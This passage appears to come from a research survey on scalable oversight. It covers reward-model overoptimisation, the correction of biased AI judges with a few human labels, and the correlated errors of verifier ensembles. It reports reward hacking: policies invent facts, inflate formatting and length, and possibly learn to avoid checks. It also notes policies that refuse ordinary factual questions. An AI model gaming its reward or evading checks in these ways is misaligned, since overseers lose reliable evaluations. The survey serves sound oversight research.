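Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so gold reward peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same labels didn't bring the improvement that came from using four times as many labels. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training earlier.

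Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error behind these curves. The first arises if the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent random noise. Selecting high scores then partly selects for high noise, and if the reward and the noise vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real. With this error alone, true reward would keep rising. They attribute its fall to a second kind of error, which arises as the policy moves away from the kinds of answers that the labels covered. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled set, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. They warn that their formulas may fail for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which their models were too weak to do.

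### Overoptimisation in later experiments

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation persists across RLHF, DPO and selection among sampled answers, and can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

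The decline in true reward is less certain. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models from the same two families of open models. Two larger reward models provided the gold score, a stand-in for true reward. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, but the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which kept the policies from drifting further. In a trial with a weaker penalty, the gold score declined more. This fits the earlier finding that the penalty works like early stopping.

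Their two reward models were equally accurate on unseen comparisons, at about 80%, but policies trained against them developed opposite faults. The researchers asked the policies about roughly 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. The Qwen reward model tended to give confident detail high scores, and policies trained against it invented facts in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% to 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama reward model did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Comparing the two reward models only by their test accuracy would not have revealed either fault.

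Wang and colleagues also examined three series of released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. In each series, structured formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training. Formatting was the largest identified source of unearned score in one of their own experiments. Together, these results suggest that the same pressure operates in ordinary training, though more formatting doesn't prove that the answers got worse.

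### More labels and fresher labels

Training a reward model on more labels narrows the gap between the proxy gain and the gain in gold reward. When Wang and colleagues selected the best of 64 answers, the gain in gold reward was smaller than the proxy gain by 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

The best true reward that a policy can reach grows much more slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why with a simple model. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and reveals nothing about the others, so a policy can at best choose the best answer among those $2M$. The top value in a sample from a bell curve rises very slowly as the sample grows. If $K$ is the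 KL divergence that the developer allows and $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Optimising beyond roughly $K=\log(pM)$ therefore cannot raise this limit without more labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling it would require increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a trillion.

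In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this square-root-of-logarithm curve explained at least 94% of the variation in peak true reward. It still fitted well when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both curves imply steeply diminishing returns. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied all the labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy.

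A developer can also choose more carefully when to collect labels. In iterated RLHF, people compare outputs from the latest policy, and the developer retrains the reward model on these comparisons, then trains the policy again. The new labels therefore cover the kinds of outputs the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds should add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward, if the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up across rounds. Going from one round to two would then add as much reward as going from two to four.

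*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and simulated labels. In the first round, true reward became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. Later rounds prevented this collapse, but for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, and restarting the policy from its original state each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version had difficulty recovering. Trusted work grows with the number of rounds, but still not with the number of outputs that the reward model scores.

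Other fixes leave the labels unchanged. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists methods that account for the reward model's uncertainty, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests using several reward models together.

Trusted checks can also be made during policy training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random sample of outputs, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score exceeded the gold score by more than a set margin. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. When training included no checks, AI judges preferred the final policy's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time. This rose to 67.2% with checks on 2% of outputs, and to 71.4% with checks on 20% and a tenth of the penalty. Checking 2% may have helped less partly because a few very large penalties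 make the training signal erratic.

Frequent checks take a lot of work, however. Each of these runs produced about 307,000 outputs, so checking 20% of them means about 61,000 checks, while the reward model learned from only 3,000 comparisons. Checking a fixed fraction of outputs also means that trusted work again grows in proportion to training. If the engineer had to do the checks herself, she would lose most of the time the reward model saved her.

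### Dividing the labels between people and AI

An AI model can supply additional labels. *Constitutional AI* used a model to judge which answers were less harmful according to a short written list of principles, the "constitution". People still provided the labels for helpfulness. One motive was speed, since the developers could change what they wanted from the model by editing the list, without collecting new human labels.

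That scheme assigns labels by topic. A finer method, called routing, decides for each comparison whether a person or a model should label it. The router estimates how likely the model is to mislabel each comparison and sends those with the highest estimates to a person.

Suppose an AI model labels 10,000 pairs of code changes. It gets 5% of the 9,000 routine pairs wrong and 40% of the 1,000 hard ones, for a total of 850 errors. An engineer has time to relabel 1,000 pairs, and her labels are correct. If she picks them at random, she removes about 85 errors. If a router sends her exactly the hard pairs, she removes 400. She would have to relabel about 4,700 randomly chosen pairs to remove as many. The other 450 errors remain because they are in routine pairs, which the router doesn't send her.

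Real routing signals may be much weaker. In one version of their training experiment, Wang and colleagues aimed the gold checks at outputs that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama reward model did. This raised the policy's win rate by 0.26 percentage points per thousand checks, compared with 0.28 for random checks at a nominal rate of 5%. The share of outputs that triggered a check also rose from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. Slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, which could mean the policy was learning to avoid checks, but the difference from random checking was too uncertain to establish this. The experiment tested only one small policy and one routing rule, and it routed checks during the policy's training, not the comparisons used to train a reward model. A better signal of where the reward model is wrong could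 still make routing worthwhile.

The main arguments for AI labels are that they are cheaper and faster to collect. A model can label a hundred thousand comparisons overnight, and nobody has to read harmful text to do it. Human labels are also far from perfect. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, and their instructions introduced a bias. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

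The main objection is that a reward model trained on AI labels learns the labeller's biases. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, which is why Aouad and colleagues still found their curve with a third of the labels reversed. But if an AI labeller always favours confident answers, training on more of its labels only makes the reward model learn that preference more precisely.

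Wang and colleagues review earlier studies which found that language models acting as judges favour their own writing and that of models trained on data from related models. In their own experiment, reward models scored answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high relative to reward models from other families, even though all were trained on the same comparisons. Optimisation did not increase this advantage, and the number of labels affected overoptimisation much more.

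The experiments with gold reward models cannot measure how much harm a labeller's bias does, because they define the labeller's verdict as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that it affects human labels too. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge harder outputs, and rewards based on debates between models are meant to make the labels more accurate. Developers can estimate the bias of an AI labeller already in use by having trusted people judge a sample of the same items, and then correct for it statistically.

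## Correcting AI judges with a few trusted labels

A company deciding whether to keep its coding agent wants to know what fraction of the agent's changes are good. Its engineer has time to judge 200 changes at twelve minutes each, while an AI judge can assess ten thousand. Statistical methods can combine the two sets of verdicts into an estimate that is as unbiased as one from the engineer's labels alone, and more precise. These methods correct only the estimate of the overall rate, so a bad change that the AI judge approved stays approved.

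### Why more AI verdicts do not remove the bias

Suppose that 80% of the agent's changes are good, and that the judge approves 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. It then approves $0.95\times0.8+0.4\times0.2$, or 84%, of all changes. Collecting more verdicts brings the average closer to 84%, not to 80%. In general, a judge that approves a fraction $a$ of good changes and $b$ of bad ones turns a true rate $x$ into

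$$y=ax+b(1-x).$$

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) uses this relation to show that a judge multiplies the difference between two systems by $a-b$. In the example that factor is 0.55, so an agent with 90% good changes would score 89.5%, and its ten-point lead would appear as 5.5 points.

Shrinking alone would leave the better system ahead, but $a$ and $b$ can differ between systems. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that the order can then reverse. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two systems also get those 80 right. Of the remaining 20 questions, one system gets 5 right and the other gets 15. Their true scores are 85 and 95, but their scores against the judge's answers are 95 and 85, because the judge marks a system wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

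A judge that agrees with human experts 85% of the time can still misestimate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, agreement would have to exceed 99% to rank leading models reliably, since those models often differ by only a few points. Errors distort the ranking mainly when they depend on which model is being judged. In one of their simulations, a judge with 60% accuracy and random errors kept the ranking almost intact.

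### The prediction-powered estimate

The engineer's 200 labels can measure the judge's bias directly if the judge gives verdicts on the same changes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, build an estimate from this comparison. Write $h$ for the human verdict and $j$ for the judge's, each 1 for a good change and 0 for a bad one. With $n$ changes that both have judged and $N$ others that only the judge has seen, the estimate is

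$$\hat\theta=\bar j_N+(\bar h_n-\bar j_n),$$

where the bars denote averages over the two sets. Say the judge approves 84% of the ten thousand changes. Among the 200, it approves 170 and the engineer approves 162, or 85% and 81%. The correction is minus four points, and the estimate is 80%. The engineer's labels alone would have given 81%. The judge's slightly higher approval rate on the 200 suggests that this sample happened to be a little better than average, and the formula adjusts for that.

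Averaged over many possible samples, $\bar j_n$ and $\bar j_N$ are equal, so they cancel and leave only the true rate. This holds for any judge, however poor, as long as both sets are random samples from the same population. Survey statisticians have long called this formula the difference estimator.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

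$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar h_n+\lambda(\bar j_N-\bar j_n).$$

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. Let $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviations of the human and AI verdicts, and $r$ the correlation between them. Because the two sets of changes are independent, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac{\lambda^2\sigma_j^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_h^2-2\lambda r\sigma_h\sigma_j+\lambda^2\sigma_j^2}{n}.$$

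With unlimited AI verdicts the first term vanishes. The second is smallest at $\lambda=r\sigma_h/\sigma_j$, where it equals

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2(1-r^2)}{n}.$$

Human labels alone give a variance of $\sigma_h^2/n$, so $n$ labels combined with the judge give the same precision as $n/(1-r^2)$ labels without it. Each label then counts as about 1.96 labels at $r=0.7$ and about 5.3 at $r=0.9$. The table shows how many labels the engineer needs to estimate a true rate of 80% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence.

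| Correlation $r$ | Worth of one label | Labels needed | Engineer's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no use of the judge) | 1 | 1,537 | 307 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 984 | 197 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 784 | 157 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 292 | 58 |

The judge in the example agrees with the engineer on 88% of changes, but the correlation $r$ between their verdicts is only 0.6. Most changes are good, so much of the agreement comes from both approving them. At the original weight of 1, each human label would be worth 1.35 labels used alone, instead of 1.56. If human and AI verdicts have equal variance, a weight of 1 makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone whenever $r$ is below 0.5.

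The ceiling resembles the one in Amdahl's law, and the resemblance is exact. For a finite number of AI verdicts, the best weight makes each human label worth

$$\frac{1}{(1-r^2)+\dfrac{r^2}{K}},\qquad K=\frac{N+n}{n}.$$

This is Amdahl's formula with $1-r^2$ as the trusted share and $K$ as the number of processors. With ten thousand AI verdicts, each of the engineer's labels is as informative as 1.55 labels would be without them, and an unlimited supply of verdicts would raise that figure by less than 0.02. The formula limits how precise the estimate can be, but not how much work it can cover. The same 784 labels are enough whether the agent writes ten thousand changes or ten million, while halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels.

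Very small sets of labels are also a problem because the company has to estimate the correction and the best weight from them. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that such corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. That test involved estimating regression coefficients, which is harder than estimating a single rate.

### Why a weaker judge cannot do better than double the labels

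Companies most want help judging their newest and strongest systems, where the judge may be the weaker model. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this case no unbiased method can use the judge to cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The proof assumes that the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the judged system succeeds. On yes-or-no questions, this means that the judge is no more accurate than the system.

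The proof first uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no method can beat the optimally weighted estimate. This step assumes yes-or-no verdicts and human labels on a random sample. The proof then uses calculus to show that $r^2$ cannot exceed one half, but counting makes the reason easier to see.

Take 1,000 changes, of which 900 are good. A judge that meets the condition makes at least 100 mistakes. If it flags $t$ of the 100 bad changes, it misses the other $100-t$, so it must also flag at least $t$ good ones. At least half of its flags are then false alarms. For yes-or-no verdicts, $r^2$ is the product of two differences:

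$$r^2=\big[P(\text{bad}\mid\text{flagged})-P(\text{bad}\mid\text{not flagged})\big]\times\big[P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{bad})-P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{good})\big].$$

If the judge's flags are better than chance, the left bracket is at most one half and the right bracket is at most one. The best such judge in this example flags all 100 bad changes and 100 good ones. Its $r^2$ is 0.44, which makes each trusted label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

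The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the system, with $\varepsilon$ no greater than one, a label can be worth at most $2/\varepsilon$. A judge with a tenth of the system's mistakes could make each label worth up to 20. The limit falls to 1.125 when the system is better than the judge and gets right everything the judge gets right, as in the reversed ranking above. High agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. If 90% of changes are good and a judge approves a random 90% of all changes, it agrees with the engineer 82% of the time and has no bias on average, but its verdicts don't help tell good changes from bad ones.

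Dorner and colleagues checked these limits against models from 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with the judge's answers. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies, they replaced human experts with GPT-4. The largest possible gain, calculated from the measured correlations, was below two in almost every case and often far below two on MMLU. The exception was leading models judging Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The gain then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model about 5% less accurate, but it remained below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

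The theorem allows larger savings where checking is much easier than doing the task. An AI judge that can run a decisive test on a piece of code may be far more accurate than the agent that wrote it. A specialised judge may also have enough training data to judge better than the system does. Choosing which items the engineer labels, instead of sampling them at random, might also get round the limit. However, when Dorner and colleagues treated MMLU's 57 subjects separately, savings above a factor of two were rare. Claude exceeded that factor in six subjects when judging the weaker GPT-4, and no judge did so when judging a stronger model.

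### Estimating the judge's error rates

The prediction-powered estimate uses only the average difference between human and AI verdicts. Some methods published in 2026 instead estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this to certify that a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit $\alpha$. A small set of human labels, the holdout, gives the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the fraction of failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the fraction of good outputs it flags. A system exactly at the limit would then have a flagged fraction of

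$$\alpha'=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

The test lowers this threshold to allow for chance, including the uncertainty in both rates. Suppose the company requires a failure rate below 25%, and that in the engineer's sample the judge flagged 22 of 38 bad changes and 8 of 162 good ones. The formula gives a threshold of 18.2%. To limit the risk of certifying a system that doesn't meet the requirement to 5%, the test lowers the threshold to 14.2%. The judge flagged 16% of the ten thousand changes, so the agent fails. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the threshold would be 17.5% and the agent would pass.

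Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap". It can be large enough that using the judge is worse than leaving it out. The engineer found faults in 19% of the 200 changes she checked, which is low enough to certify the agent without any AI verdicts. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which adding the judge helps. In this example, a judge that misses two faults in five doesn't meet that condition, but one that flagged 95% of bad changes and 5% of good ones would.

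In the paper's experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, prediction-powered tests usually detected safe systems more often than the test that estimates the judge's error rates. But estimating those rates lets a company see what is wrong with its judge and choose a better one. It has to choose using separate labels, because picking the judge that looks best on the holdout would overstate that judge's accuracy.

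*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates together. It restricts each error rate to a range that the human labels make plausible, which prevents wild estimates when labels are few. The method accepts a little bias in exchange for less variance, so the theorem about unbiased methods does not apply to it. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% relative to the strongest alternative. If this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels, which is a useful but modest saving.

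*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes comparing several imperfect AI judges instead of collecting human labels. This requires the judges' errors to be independent after accounting for features such as the difficulty of each item. The paper recommends collecting human labels where that assumption is doubtful, as it is for judges with shared errors.

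### When comparisons cannot reveal the bias

Many AI judges compare two answers instead of scoring one, and they often favour longer or more elaborate answers. A common remedy adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model, the same model that turns comparisons into scores for reward models, and then subtracts its estimated effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone cannot provide that estimate. Let $\theta_i$ be the quality of answer $i$, $x_i$ its length and $c$ the judge's preference for length. The comparisons depend only on the apparent quality

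$$\theta_i+c\,x_i.$$

For any number $\delta$, adding $\delta x_i$ to each quality score and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves this sum unchanged. If long answers keep winning, they may be better or the judge may favor length, and both explanations predict the same verdicts. In 48 sets of real AI comparisons, the data carried no information about $c$, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

The software still reports a value for $c$, because the usual method assumes that quality and length are unrelated. Where good answers tend to be longer, the correction removes real quality. This happened on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, where the share of the best summaries that the ranking recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven chatbot answers to each prompt, it fell from 0.58 to 0.52. That result is weaker evidence of harm, because Nectar's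 reference rankings came from GPT-4, which rewards detail.

By contrast, correcting for length and formatting helped on LLMBar, where researchers had deliberately made some of the worse answers attractive. On one such subset, it raised agreement with the human verdicts from 0.58 to 0.86. Xu and colleagues fit this correction using human labels, which supply the information that the comparisons lack.

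One proposal is to apply the correction only if the corrected ranking matches a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the original ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. However, the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 6% of sets. The rule also rejected many helpful corrections, applying only 59% of them when it had 40 trusted comparisons.

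Another solution is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. The two versions are equal in quality by construction, so any consistent preference must come from the judge. Showing each pair in both orders also reveals a preference for the first or second position. In code review, the company could have the judge compare identical changes with plain and elaborate descriptions. This would reveal a bias towards elaborate descriptions, but not a bias towards a kind of fault that nobody thought to vary.

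### When the judged system changes

A correction measured on one version of the agent may be wrong for the next. Suppose an update lowers the share of good changes from 80% to 75% and makes faults harder to spot, so that the judge now approves 70% of bad changes instead of 40%. The judge's approval rate rises to 89%. The company would subtract the old four-point bias, get 85%, and conclude that the agent had improved by five points when it had declined by five.

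Even if the judge's error rates stay the same, the bias depends on the share of changes that are good. If 90% of an agent's changes were good, the judge's estimate in the original example would be half a point too low instead of four points too high. A correction based on the error rates would handle this case because it inverts the formula for $y$ instead of subtracting a fixed amount, but it would still fail for the subtler faults.

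Collot and colleagues recommend testing judges on outputs from several models, so that the labels can show how a judge's bias differs between models. However, a judge's average bias on earlier models may not match its bias on a new one. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, developers have to estimate the bias again for every model they evaluate.

The amount of trusted work therefore grows with the number of agent versions, not the number of outputs. A company that releases a new agent every month and wants the two-point precision in the table, with a judge at $r=0.7$, needs about 9,400 labels a year. At twelve minutes each, that is roughly a full-time job for one engineer. If the company also trains the agent on the judge's verdicts, the agent may drift during training towards faults that the judge misses, as policies do when trained on reward models. Labels collected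 before training are then of little use for evaluating the trained agent.

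## Pools of weak verifiers and their shared errors

A company can have several cheap checkers examine every code change and combine their verdicts to catch bad changes that a single AI judge would approve. The classic argument for doing so is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows.

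Suppose each checker judges 70% of changes correctly. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784.$$

With nine checkers the figure is 90%, and with 25 it is 98%. None of this takes any of the engineer's time.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each checker has only a 40% chance of detecting a subtle security hole, a majority of nine detects it 27% of the time. A checker that is right on 70% of all changes may well be right on fewer than half of the hard ones. The company could instead stop a change whenever any checker flags it, and nine independent checkers would then catch 99% of these holes. But if each checker also flags 10% of good changes, the company would stop 61% of its good changes.

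### The effective number of checkers

Write each checker's error as 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $c$ be the correlation between the errors of any two checkers. The average of $n$ errors combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $c\sigma^2$ each, so its variance is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)c\,\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}.$$

For $m$ independent checkers the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent checkers that the pool is worth:

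$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}=\frac{1}{c+\frac{1-c}{n}}.$$

The right-hand form is Amdahl's formula with the correlation in place of the trusted share. At $c=0.2$, ten checkers are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and no number of checkers is equivalent to more than 5.

This count describes how much the average vote varies, but it does not determine the majority's accuracy, which also depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose that all checkers misjudge the same 8% of changes and each errs independently on 24% of the others. Each checker is then right about 70% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.2. The majority vote of five independent checkers with the same accuracy would be right 84% of the time, while that of nine checkers from this pool would be right 88% of the time. Adding more checkers can never raise the pool's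 accuracy above 92%, because they all fail on the same 8%.

### How often language models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were picked at random. Among 349 models on questions with up to ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different developers.

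Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, remove this effect with a measure they call CAPA:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the models give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that are 70% accurate on four-option questions would agree 52% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2/3$). If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is $0.24/0.48=0.5$. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability.

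Goel and colleagues also had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

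*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much these similarities weaken a panel. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. The majority of the nine was right on 72.0% of pairs, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. A simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%.

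All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. Independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake. Some of the pairs are ambiguous, so an answer counted as wrong may only be an unpopular reading. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On a separate test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, it was equivalent to 2.0.

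Results from law are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The overlap in errors can vary greatly between pairs of models, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs on graduate-level science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. A large gap in accuracy also lowers this figure, so a low value doesn't always mean that the two models reason differently.

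### What reward-model ensembles left unfixed

Researchers met the same problem earlier when they tried to prevent overoptimisation of reward models. If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should score badly with the rest. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text each one saw. They then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds.

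The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons but disagreed about the answers that optimisation produced, especially when the models came from different initial training runs. In one test, each reward model or ensemble picked the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared that summary with an ordinary one. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3% when an ensemble of five from one initial run did, and 90% when the five came from different runs.

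Some faults persisted in every ensemble. About 8% of chatbot answers in the human-labelled examples were in list format, compared with roughly half of the trained policy's answers. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which left less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these faults, so averaging their scores did not reveal them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the policy had moved far from the labelled examples, to answers where all the reward models made the same errors when extrapolating.

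Later designs, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs by having its members share most of their parameters or by averaging the parameters into one model. Those that start from one base model lose the differences in initial training that had helped most.

### Weaver: weighting verifiers by their agreement

A plain vote also wastes information when some verifiers are much better than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which estimates each verifier's reliability with very few labels. It converts all scores to yes-or-no votes, discards the poorest verifiers and infers the accuracy of the others from how often they agree.

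To see how agreement can reveal accuracy, let $\pi$ be the fraction of answers that are correct, which Weaver estimates from labels on about 1% of the data. Let $d_i$ be the rate at which verifier $i$ approves correct answers minus the rate at which it approves wrong ones. If verifiers err independently once the correctness of the answer is given, the covariance between the votes of $i$ and $j$ is

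$$C_{ij}=\pi(1-\pi)\,d_i d_j.$$

Three verifiers give three such equations, and solving them for the first verifier gives

$$d_1^2=\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{\pi(1-\pi)\,C_{23}}.$$

Suppose half the answers are correct and the covariances are $C_{12}=0.12$, $C_{13}=0.08$ and $C_{23}=0.06$. Then $d_1=0.8$, $d_2=0.6$ and $d_3=0.4$. This method uses correctness labels only to estimate $\pi$. Weaver fits these equations for all pairs at once. It then combines the votes using Bayes' rule, so an approval from a verifier that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds that an answer is correct.

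This inference fails when verifiers share errors. If the second and third verifiers also make the same mistakes, $C_{23}$ might double to 0.12. The estimate for the first verifier would then fall from 0.8 to 0.57, and the estimate for the second would rise from 0.6 to 0.85. The method would rank the second verifier above the first because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Weaver's results were nevertheless strong. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each question on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and 33 verifiers scored them:

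| How the system chose an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Running all the verifiers took about 35 times as much computation as writing the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computation for verification by 99.97%, which reduced the total, including writing the answers, by about 97%. The small model inherits any errors the verifiers shared, as a reward model inherits its labeller's errors.

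An outside check found that the method works better on some tasks than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used Weaver's published scores to choose among answers from an older Llama model. Accuracy was 86% to 93% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only about 43% on the science test GPQA, where a single call to an AI judge reached 46% to 49%. Weaver's own table lists 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a smaller selection of those questions, but the two results can't be compared directly because the models and questions differ. Still, a company would be wise to test such a score on its own tasks before relying on it.

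### Why more attempts stop helping

A perfect verifier would let a developer buy accuracy with computation, since the agent could keep trying until one attempt succeeded. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that a verifier which sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a limit on this, whatever the budget. Iyengar gives the exact formula for a system that submits a random one of the accepted attempts. If an attempt is correct with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a fraction $\tau$ of correct attempts and $f$ of wrong ones, the chance of submitting a correct answer after $N$ attempts is

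$$S_N=\frac{\tau p}{q}\big(1-(1-q)^N\big),\qquad q=\tau p+f(1-p).$$

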